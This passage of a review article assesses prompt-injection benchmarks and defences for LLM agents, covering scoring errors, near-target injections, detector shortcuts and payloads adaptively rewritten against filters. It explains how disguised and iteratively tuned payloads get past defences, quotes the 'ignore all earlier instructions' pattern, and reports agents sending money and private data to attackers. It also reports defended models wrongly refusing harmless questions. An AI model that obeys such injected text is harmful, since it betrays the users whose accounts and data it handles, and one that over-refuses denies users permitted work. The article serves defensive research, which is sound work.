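| PromptGuard 2 | Detects injections | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama model trained to resist injections | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools in advance | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | Sets and updates permissions for tools | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
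| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The CaMeL defense writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, so nothing in an email can add a step. This stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and left most tasks working. But every task in AgentDyn needs a step that the agent learns about only from a tool output, so CaMeL completed none of them. Tool Filter failed similarly because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later.

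PromptGuard 2 worked well when there was no attack but lost much of its utility under attack. When it detects a payload, it discards the whole tool output, including any information the agent needs. It also missed enough payloads to leave the attack success rate at 27.2%.

Meta-SecAlign had the best balance of ASR and utility on AgentDyn, although it did worse than on AgentDojo, where its ASR was 1.9% and its utility under attack was about 80%. The Llama model it was built from had an ASR of 11.9% on AgentDyn, compared with Meta-SecAlign's 9.0%, but completed only 10% of the tasks even when there was no attack. The Llama model's ASR may be low partly because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacks, so the comparison may understate how much Meta-SecAlign's training helped.

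These defences also stopped newer models from completing tasks. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks when undefended, but none with ProtectAI, Tool Filter or CaMeL. The benchmark's payloads rarely succeeded against newer models even without a defence, with an ASR of 0.0% to 5.6% across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the model and the type of attack. For recent models, AgentDyn is therefore more useful for measuring how much legitimate work a defence prevents than how many attacks it stops.

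AgentDyn has its own unrealistic features. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example when a service required a one-time code, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking, though many deployed agents would be right to ask. Some of the legitimate instructions are also hard to tell from attacks. In one shopping scenario, a friend emails the user about a discount website and tells her to enter her account's email address there. The benchmark counts it as an error if a detector flags this message, but many security advisers would flag it too.

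Benchmark designers also choose the proportion of tasks that require replanning, which is about 6% in AgentDojo and 100% in AgentDyn. CaMeL's usefulness to a company would depend on the proportion in that company's own work. If a tenth of its tasks required replanning, the company might accept the loss in return for strong protection.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks largely lack context-dependent tasks, such as those that require replanning. They reviewed five benchmarks, including InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, and concluded that in all of them the user's prompt alone determines what the agent should do. This is slightly overstated for AgentDojo, where Li and colleagues counted six exceptions, but it is true of the great majority of its tasks.

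Tasks in which the user's request settles every action in advance are simpler for both attackers and defenders. The attacker has to make the agent do something extra, and the payload need not refer to anything else in the inbox, so one template can serve for every test case. A defence can block any action that the request did not imply. A low attack success rate then shows that the defence can stop unrelated actions, which may be much easier than protecting an agent that has to make decisions based on what it reads.

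Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to book whichever of two hotels is cheaper. An attacker who plants a false price does not need an extra action. The agent makes one booking, with the right tool, at the wrong hotel. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around tasks of this kind. Its attacks try to:

- make the agent use a different tool from the one the user specified;
- change a detail that the agent copies from a tool output, such as an account number;
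- supply false facts that send the agent down the wrong branch of an if-then instruction;
- disrupt a calculation or comparison;
- exploit a user's request to follow the instructions in a document.

They tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Two that supervise the agent's actions, Progent and Melon, reduced the ASR to almost zero when the attacker wanted the agent to use a different tool or exploited an instruction to follow a document. Against altered details, false facts and corrupted calculations, they were little better than no defence. They could check whether the agent was allowed to make a booking but not whether it had chosen the hotel for the right reason. The results come from one small model, now well behind the frontier, so the rates may not hold for other models. The defences would have the same limitation with a stronger model, because a permission check would still have no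 information about which price is true.

Most published defences may share this problem. Wang and colleagues classified 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed as unable to support context-dependent tasks. Their search ended in October 2025, so the count excludes later designs.

If fixed templates understate the danger, payloads written for a particular task should work better. Li and colleagues wrote such payloads by hand and tested them on three newer models. The ASR rose from 0.4% with AgentDojo's standard template to 2.1% with the handwritten payloads for GPT-5-mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% for GPT-5.1, and from 0.9% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These increases are small, at least for payloads that kept the benchmark's original goals.

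### Attack goals close to the user's request

Changing what the attacker asks for had a much larger effect. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied near-target injections, in which the attacker seeks a result that resembles the correct one but contains an error or does harm. For example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. In a conventional injection, the attacker tells the model to abandon the announcement and print an unrelated word, whereas in a near-target injection the attacker asks for the same announcement with a start time of 11 a.m.

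A model trained to reject obvious changes of subject might accept the altered announcement. To test this, Gong and colleagues took tasks from AgentDojo, AgentDyn and ten datasets in which a model answers questions about documents, summarises them or continues computer code. For each task, a language model proposed incorrect or harmful variants of the right answer or next action and wrote an instruction to produce each one. The researchers compared these attacks with conventional ones that had a fixed, unrelated goal, using the same injection points and allowing three attempts per case for both.

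The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Each cell lists the rates for fixed goals, incorrect results and harmful results, in that order:

| Model | Document and code tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.2 / 36.7 / 18.4 | 1.6 / 21.5 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 31.6 / 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 / 33.0 / 13.9 | 2.3 / 32.4 / 5.7 | 2.1 / 32.0 / 14.7 |
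| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 / 9.6 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 10.9 / 4.1 | 1.0 / 16.8 / 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 / 19.2 / 4.1 | 1.5 / 7.5 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 16.5 / 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 / 35.7 / 12.7 | 4.4 / 27.6 / 12.8 | 0.0 / 41.0 / 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 / 51.3 / 32.8 | 5.9 / 32.2 / 8.3 | 1.0 / 43.4 / 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 / 36.2 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 16.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 35.3 / 11.8 |

Near-target attacks succeeded more often than fixed-goal attacks for every model in all three settings. The researchers wrote the payloads before the tests, used them unchanged for every model and added no wording to make them more persuasive. A model with an ASR close to zero on a standard benchmark can therefore still be easy to mislead about the details of its task.

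The comparison is most reliable for the document and code tasks, where the same language-model judge scored all the attacks. Three human experts checked 300 of those runs, and their majority verdict agreed with the judge in 91% to 93% of cases. Errors at that rate could not easily explain GPT-5.6 Sol's increase from 0.4% to 33.0%, but they could explain the difference between 2.4% and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5. In the agent tests, part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a near-target attack could succeed as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, whereas a fixed-goal attack had to produce the required final state.

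Some of the incorrect results would also be of little use to an attacker. In one banking case, the payload delays a recurring payment by a day. Harmful results are closer to what a criminal would want, and their rates rose less. On AgentDojo, for example, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.8% for Claude Opus 5 and from 2.3% to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The language model that wrote the payloads also had an advantage over most real attackers, because its input included the user's request and a correct answer or next action. A stranger who sends an email rarely knows what the recipient will ask an agent to do with it, but could make a good guess for predictable jobs such as paying invoices.

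### The case for plain test content

Simple test content makes it easier to tell why a result changed. AgentDyn differs from AgentDojo in its tasks, page formats, number of tools and injection points, so the fivefold rise in Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate could have come from any of these. Sakib and colleagues could attribute the differences in their results to placement because they moved one payload and changed nothing else.

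Tests that use fixed, plain content are also easier to repeat. Shire and Kim froze all their test sets and published each file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so another team can confirm that it is using the same texts. Nobody could do this with a working inbox, which changes every day and contains other people's private messages.

Researchers could keep most of these advantages by adding realistic features one at a time. For example, they could present the same email as plain text and as HTML, or with and without a genuine request beside the payload. This would show how much each feature changes the ASR, but estimating a deployed agent's ASR would also require knowing how common each feature is in the material that agent reads. Li and colleagues wrote AgentDyn's content to their own rules of realism rather than sampling it from real mailboxes. Shire and Kim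 likewise warn that their false-alarm rates cannot predict a deployed detector's unless its users know how much of their traffic contains security-related language.

Shire and Kim's larger set of harmless texts contained 600 that they had written for the purpose and 872 from public collections of chatbot prompts and conversations. When they added harmless texts that resembled attacks to the training data, two of their detectors almost stopped flagging the texts they had written but still flagged many of the public ones. Adding more examples of the same kind did not close the gap. The public texts were not emails or web pages, but a mail filter tuned on invented newsletters could wrongly flag real ones in the same way.

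## How the construction and scoring of a test move the attack rate

A mistake in a benchmark's code or scoring rules can distort its results even when its emails and web pages are realistic. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports several such mistakes in Agent Security Bench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The researchers found them while testing their own defence, then repaired Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo and reran the tests.

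### Tools the agent never chose

Agent Security Bench makes the agent plan before it acts, splitting each request into at least two steps and naming the tools it wants for each. In an example from the audit, a financial agent assessing an investment in a new sector picks a market-data tool for one step and a portfolio tool for the other. The benchmark then rewrites the plan so that both steps list every available tool, including the attacker's, which applies for fraudulent loans. A call to that tool counts as a successful attack, even though the agent's original plan didn't include it.

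Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.58% to 9.25% when they let it choose freely from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's. The higher figure, which their text rounds to 70%, seems to come from the wrong row of their results, the one for GPT-4o with a defence that puts delimiters around tool outputs. The rate with no defence was 67.50%. With either starting figure, most of the original ASR came from the benchmark's interference with the plan.

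The repair lowered the rate much less for the other two models, from 62.58% to 52.92% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13.92% to 10.75% for Qwen3 8B. Llama's rate may still overstate its vulnerability to the attack. According to the audit, it tends to call every available tool at every step, so it would probably call the attacker's tool even without a payload. A control run with the attack tools but no payload would measure how often this happens.

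Llama also scored 100% on benign utility by calling every tool, because the benchmark checks only which tools the agent calls and ignores their order. According to the audit, the benchmark sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls an attack tool. The audit's own figures contradict this, because Llama's ASR and utility under attack add up to 159%, and under that rule they could not exceed 100%.

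### The bill that disappeared

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file. The intact file lists a car rental for 98.70 and the account to pay. In the attacked version, the payload replaces both details, leaving only a title and two column headings from the bill. GPT-4o followed the attacker's instructions, sending 0.01 to the attacker's account with a private detail from the user's transaction history in the subject line. It then returned to the bill and asked the user what to pay.

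The benchmark recorded a successful attack and a failed user task. But the payload had overwritten the bill, so even an agent that ignored the payload could not have paid it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the payload below the bill and tried again, GPT-4o still sent the attacker the 0.01, but it also paid the 98.70. Overwriting the bill had therefore lowered utility under attack without changing the outcome of the attack.

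Some of AgentDojo's checks were also too strict about counting. In one chat task, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The original check required Alice's inbox to grow by exactly one message. An agent that split its summary in two would fail, and so would an agent that sent the summary and then obeyed a payload telling it to send Alice a link. The repaired check looks at content instead. (The run printed in the audit shows only the attacker's link going to Alice, so either the record is incomplete or the new check is too lenient.)

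The case of the extra link is debatable because AgentDojo's original definition of utility under attack excludes runs with adversarial side effects. Part of the improvement after the repairs may therefore come from a looser definition of success.

The repairs raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. The largest rise was in the chat environment, from 65.08% to 84.76%. The ASR stayed almost the same, at 34.22% before and 34.32% after, and benign utility fell slightly, from 83.02% to 81.97%. Attacks had appeared to lower GPT-4o's utility by about 22 percentage points in the original benchmark, but lowered it by only about 10 in the repaired one. The original benchmark also overstated the benefit of the researchers' own defence, a filter on tool outputs, which seemed to add 7 points of utility under attack but added less than half a point in the repaired version.

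### An attack rate without a utility score

InjecAgent does not measure utility, or whether the agent completes the user's task, so its ASR alone cannot show whether a defence is careful or simply blocks everything. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used an injection detector to reduce GPT-4o's ASR on the benchmark's more emphatic attacks from 3.8% to zero. They also added attacks to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and tried a detector there. The ASR was again zero, but benign utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

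The emphatic version of InjecAgent's payloads puts an order to ignore all earlier instructions before the attacker's request. Compared with the plain version, it raised the ASR from 69.3% to 93.0% for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 8.3% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore such obvious attacks. The gap between the two models is therefore 61 points with the plain wording and 89 points with the emphatic wording.

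Some of InjecAgent's attacks are hard to recognise as attacks. In one case, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the email asks for an emergency vehicle to get priority at certain junctions. An agent with no other information might reasonably treat this request as part of the task. Counting every such action as a successful attack raises the ASR.

### Starting to obey and finishing the attack

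Evtimov and colleagues used different kinds of scoring for the two rates they reported for WASP. For the rate at which agents started to obey a payload, GPT-4o read each run's actions and reasoning and judged whether the agent had left the user's task. For the rate of completed attacks, a program checked the final state of the website, for example whether the attacker had become an owner of the user's project.

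The table gives both rates in percent, for models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Agent | Started to obey | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard browsing software | 34.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, web pages supplied as tool outputs | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, standard browsing software | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, same software plus a warning about web content | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 3.6 |
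| o1, capabilities described in the system message | 85.7 | 16.7 |
| o1, capabilities described in the developer message | 58.3 | 15.5 |

A small change in how the developer sets up o1 lowered the share of runs that went off course by 27 percentage points but hardly affected the share of attacks completed, which was 16.7% in one setup and 15.5% in the other (14 and 13 of the 84 cases). For GPT-4o-mini, the two rates moved in opposite directions. Supplying pages as tool outputs was supposed to help, because OpenAI had trained the model to give such text the lowest priority. With this setup, more runs went off course but no attack succeeded. The agent may simply have been too unskilled to finish either the user's task or the attacker's, since it completed only 29.8% of its user tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% in the standard software.

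Evtimov and colleagues examined one set of GPT-4o runs covering all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of the runs, the agent's first action after reading the payload served the attacker. It then often clicked on something irrelevant, and occasionally returned to the user's request. Such attacks depend on the payload as well as the agent's competence, and better payloads can make a large difference. On goals that its own automated attacks had already achieved, *MUZZLE* (2026) reports success rates of 86.7% for those attacks and 20% for WASP's fixed templates.

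The rate of completed attacks is the better measure of the harm an agent would do now. The rate at which it starts to obey the attacker is an early warning about more capable successors, but only if they are just as easy to mislead, and newer models may not be. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with pop-ups 52.4% of the time, and pop-ups led to a completed attack 17.1% of the time. GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of the pop-ups. For each of the four kinds of attack built into the web environment, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Both models were still vulnerable to the attacks that the benchmark classes as direct prompt injection, which succeeded against them in about a third of cases.

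### Placing the agent in front of the payload

An attack cannot succeed if the agent never reaches the payload. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which mostly work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Its test environment joins a virtual desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a cloud drive. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page that contained the payload, so most tests began with scripted actions that put the agent on that page.

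They also ran 50 cases in which the agents had to find their own way. The ASRs, in percent, were:

| Agent | Placed at the payload | Finding its own way |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, with a user who responds to its warnings | 46 | 10 |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 50 |

Placing the agent at the payload tests how it responds to hostile text. Letting it navigate also tests whether it would come across that text. A company that wants to know its present risk needs the attack rate measured with navigation, but a developer trying to improve a model learns little from attacks that failed because the agent got lost.

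The 50 cases were among the most successful attacks in the researchers' earlier tests, so neither column gives the rate for a typical attack. Cases chosen for high scores also tend to score lower on a second run, which probably explains some of the drop. Navigation mattered too. Liao and colleagues examined the 25 failed attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by hand and found that the agent did not reach the payload in 15, could not finish the attacker's task in seven, and ignored the payload in only three.

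Later Claude models navigated better. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 83% on these cases, with only two navigation failures. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an ASR of 50%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in all 25 attacks that failed against it, while those against Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly because the model lacked the competence to complete them.

The scores for OpenAI's Operator agent depend heavily on an assumption about its user. Operator asks for approval before critical actions and pauses when it suspects an injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as failed if a warning appeared, or if Operator asked for approval while carrying out the attacker's instructions. On the full benchmark, the ASR was 7.6% under this rule and 30.9% with a user who approved everything. A real user who sometimes approves actions without reading would presumably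 produce a rate between the two.

The researchers ran every case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate on the full benchmark was 42.9% by this rule. Its single-run rate must lie between about 17%, if all the cases were equally vulnerable, and 42.9%, if each attack either always or never worked.

The choice of attacker goals also affected the average. In the main tests, no agent succeeded in stealing data through the forum or the cloud drive, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the cloud-drive cases. Theft took many steps, while tampering with the user's files or settings often took a single command. GPT-4o's ASR for tampering goals was above 90% on all three platforms. A benchmark with more theft goals and fewer tampering goals would have made the same agent look safer.

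### Many cases from few tasks

When test cases reuse the same goals or tasks, a large number of cases can make a result look more precise than it is. Liao and colleagues built their 864 cases from nine user goals and 24 attacker goals, with two versions of each goal. WASP's 84 cases come from four user goals, 21 attacker goals and two payload templates. AgentDojo's original 629 cases share 97 user tasks, or about 6.5 cases per task.

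Cases with the same user task tend to have the same outcome. If an agent finishes a task without opening the poisoned email, every attack on that task fails, and the sixth failure adds very little to the evidence from the first. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the correction that the statistician Kish devised for surveys:

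design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of cases per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of cases that share a task. It is 0 if sharing a task makes no difference and 1 if all the cases in a task always have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect, and it equals the number of independent cases that would provide the same information.

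Suppose an agent has an ASR of 10% on AgentDojo's 629 cases, and assume that ρ is 0.3. This value is only an illustration and does not come from AgentDojo's results. The design effect is 1 + (6.48 − 1) × 0.3, or about 2.64, and the effective sample size is 629 ÷ 2.64, or about 238. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 238) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

Treating all 629 cases as independent would give a margin of only 2.3 points. The result depends on the assumed correlation:

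| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 629 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 406 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 238 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 97 | 6.0 |

The 3.8-point margin may still be too small, because the cases also share attacker goals. Each of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals appears in about 23 cases. Grouping the cases by attacker goal instead, with the same assumed ρ, gives an effective sample size of 82 and a margin of 6.5 points. A full analysis would account for both kinds of overlap.

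Researchers who have the outcome of every case can estimate these correlations instead of assuming them. Standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related results, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited by *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing model evaluations. Tripling the standard error means a design effect of nine.

The usual corrections become unreliable when a test has very few tasks. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum, because the calculation tends to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. AgentDojo has enough user tasks, but WASP's four user goals and the nine used by Liao and colleagues are far too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the usual confidence intervals for small tests with related questions.

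Running the same cases again does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which cases were chosen. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an ASR of 9.25% ± 0.25 for GPT-4o on the repaired Agent Security Bench. Even if the benchmark's 400 cases were independent, the 95% margin for a single run would be about 2.8 points, so the ± 0.25 probably reflects only variation between runs. A comparison between two agents can be more precise than either agent's own ASR if both face the same cases and their results are compared case by case, because the difficulty of those cases affects both agents.

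All these margins of error reflect how results might vary across other tasks of the same kind, but they don't account for inboxes and websites that a benchmark never sampled. Adding a thousand tasks to AgentDojo's simulated bank would shrink the margin, but they would still measure only how the agent behaves in that bank.

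## How defences and models come to fit a fixed benchmark

One of AgentDojo's stock attacks wraps every attacker goal in the same message, which starts with a fixed tag and claims to come from the user. A filter that deleted everything after that tag would have an attack success rate (ASR) close to 0%, but would be useless against an attacker who left the tag out. Few developers would build such a filter on purpose, but they can end up with something similar in four ways:

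- **Contamination.** The benchmark's own text gets into a model's training data. The model may then be able to continue one of the test emails word for word, or may do better on the published emails than on rewritten ones with the same meaning.
- **Training on attacks of the same style.** Developers train a model or detector on other attacks that share the benchmark's wording or layout. A search of the training data for the benchmark finds nothing. The signs are more missed attacks when the style changes, and false alarms on harmless texts that look like attacks.
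- **Tuning to the public cases.** A defence's authors run the benchmark repeatedly and adjust a prompt, a threshold or a rule until the score improves. The defence then does worse on new cases built to the same recipe, and its code may contain settings for one particular benchmark.
- **Selective publication.** Authors try many versions and report the one that scored best. Their published scores are then better, on average, than the scores other teams get when they rerun the same defence.

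A drop in performance on new attacks does not by itself show what caused it. A detector might miss them because of its training data or because its developers chose a threshold that suited the old attacks.

### Testing a detector on an unfamiliar source

The effect of familiar data is easiest to measure in injection detectors, because retraining them on different selections of text takes little compute. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, requests for harmful content and indirect injections, some from InjecAgent, and the harmless texts included real company emails. A language model processed each text, and a simple classifier used the model's internal activations to score how likely the text was to be malicious.

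Fomin measured performance by AUC, also written AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers usually estimate AUC with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts together, split them into five parts, train the classifier on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been tested. Each time, the classifier trains on thousands of texts from the same datasets as the test texts, though never on the test texts themselves. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers instead train on all the datasets except one and test on that one. This is closer to what happens when an attacker's texts come from none of the detector's training sources.

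With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means the classifier ranked a harmless text above an attack in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in 88 of every 1,000 when the dataset was new. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Separate test sets drawn from the same datasets as the training texts did not reveal this drop and gave an AUC of 0.997.

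Part of the explanation is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts. A classifier could do well on these by recognising the dataset, for example by treating anything formatted like a company email as safe. This was feasible, since a second classifier could identify a text's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But a gap of 12.5 points remained when Fomin looked only at five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless texts.

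To find out which features the classifier relied on, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after the removal of each dataset in turn:

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 in the full classifier to 0.3 when one dataset is removed, its retention is 0.15, so most of its apparent value depended on that dataset. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were dataset shortcuts of this kind. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

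The gap probably overstates the effect of shortcuts. Removing a dataset can also remove the only examples of a real type of attack, and a classifier may then miss that type even if it didn't rely on formatting. Fomin's main figure also combines scores from classifiers trained on different data. A score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each, which could lower the combined AUC. The basic result would still hold, because accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by between 1 and 25 points.

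### Shortcuts in defended models

Models trained to resist injections can learn similar shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for three of them in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. They used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake.

The first test put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt. Attacks in the training data often come after some harmless text, so a model could learn to reject whatever comes later. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

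| Model | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The same training could make a model look safe on a benchmark that puts every payload at the end of a tool output. It might protect less well against a payload at the start, although these tests included no attacks.

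The researchers also found that adding single words common in attacks, such as "override", to harmless prompts increased false refusals by up to 50%, while neutral technical words of similar length had no such effect. The third shortcut was subject matter, and accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics missing from the defence's training data.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that detectors can also rely on alarming content. The study tested three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of these attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. All three tended to miss instructions that changed what the model did without sounding harmful,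 such as an order to answer in another language.

Lowering the threshold slightly would have caught few of the missed attacks, because the detectors gave them an average attack probability of 1% or less. The exact miss rates are less certain because only about four of the public collection's 399 harmless prompts determined each threshold, and one attack category had only 60 examples.

### A filter with a perfect score

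Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the benchmark errors described earlier while testing a filter they call the Sanitizer. It is a language model that receives the user's request and each tool output, then rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o as both agent and filter, it reduced the ASR on AgentDojo to almost exactly 0%.

They compared it with PromptArmor (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a similar defence that uses a language model to find the injected text, then deletes the matching passage from the tool output. In its developers' own tests on AgentDojo, PromptArmor reduced the ASR from 54.53% to 0.47% with GPT-4o as the filter, and to 0.00% with GPT-4.1.

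Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked both defences in AgentDojo's chat environment, in three stages. They began with a stock attack. Where it failed, they tried seven new templates that disguised the payload as routine or trusted information, sometimes with an obvious fake attack nearby to distract the filter. If those failed too, a language model that had been told about the defence rewrote the payload up to ten times, using the defence's responses as feedback. The table gives the percentage of all cases in which each stage added a success:

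| Stage | Sanitizer | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Stock attack | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Disguised payloads | 12.5 | 64.0 |
| Payloads rewritten against the defence | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 30.0 | 75.5 |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the disguised payloads, which were written in advance. The attacker only had to stop using the familiar style, without searching for a weakness in each case. The Sanitizer resisted more of the disguised payloads, and more than half of its failures came from the rewritten payloads.

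The totals allow up to 18 attempts per case, so they are not comparable with single-attempt ASR. But extra attempts alone do not explain the Sanitizer's 30%, because the stock attack never succeeded in repeated runs in the same environment.

The comparison between the two defences is less reliable than the rise in each. The Sanitizer's developers chose the templates, and their filter might have done worse on a different set. Shi and colleagues say that PromptArmor withstood their own adaptive attacks, but such tests have been a poor guide before. In image recognition, a 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

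### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 study as one of its precedents. The benchmark generates new payloads for each combination of agent and defence. It keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn and replaces only the attacks.

For each attacker goal and injection point, AutoDojo starts with payloads from existing attacks and ranks them by how many user tasks each one compromises. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, looks for reasons why some payloads did better than others, then writes a new one, usually by changing or combining the most successful. AutoDojo tests the new payload, adds it to the list and repeats the process six times. The attacking model gets only the number of successes, not the agent's reasoning or the name of the defence in use, although its instructions describe the main types of defence.

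Ma and colleagues ran ten defences in three of AgentDojo's environments, with 389 attacked cases. They left out the office workspace because the agents had often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's there. The table shows results in percent for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The two columns for each model give the ASR with the stock attack and with AutoDojo's payloads:

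| Defence | Benign utility, GPT-4o-mini | Stock, GPT-4o-mini | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Stock, GPT-5.4-mini | AutoDojo, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Reminder before each tool output | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Spotlighting | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| PromptGuard | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
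| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

PIGuard blocked every stock attack on both models, but AutoDojo's payloads raised the attack success rate against it to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. The rate against DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injected instructions, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. In both cases the agent, environment and defence stayed the same, so the new payloads are the most likely reason for the increase.

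Progent, CaMeL and ROPE held up better because they restrict what the agent can do, whatever the payload contains. ROPE, for example, blocks a call if a sensitive detail such as an account number comes from outside content rather than from the user. CaMeL reduced benign utility on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 26.3%, while Progent and ROPE reduced it much less. Several members of the AutoDojo team also developed ROPE, so an independent attack on it would be useful. To save money, the researchers developed the payloads for Progent and DRIFT against a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final tests, so an attacker who used the real configuration might do better.

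Some of AutoDojo's rates are lower than the stock attack's because the benchmark had to report a newly written payload, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk. Ma and colleagues also ran the tests only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

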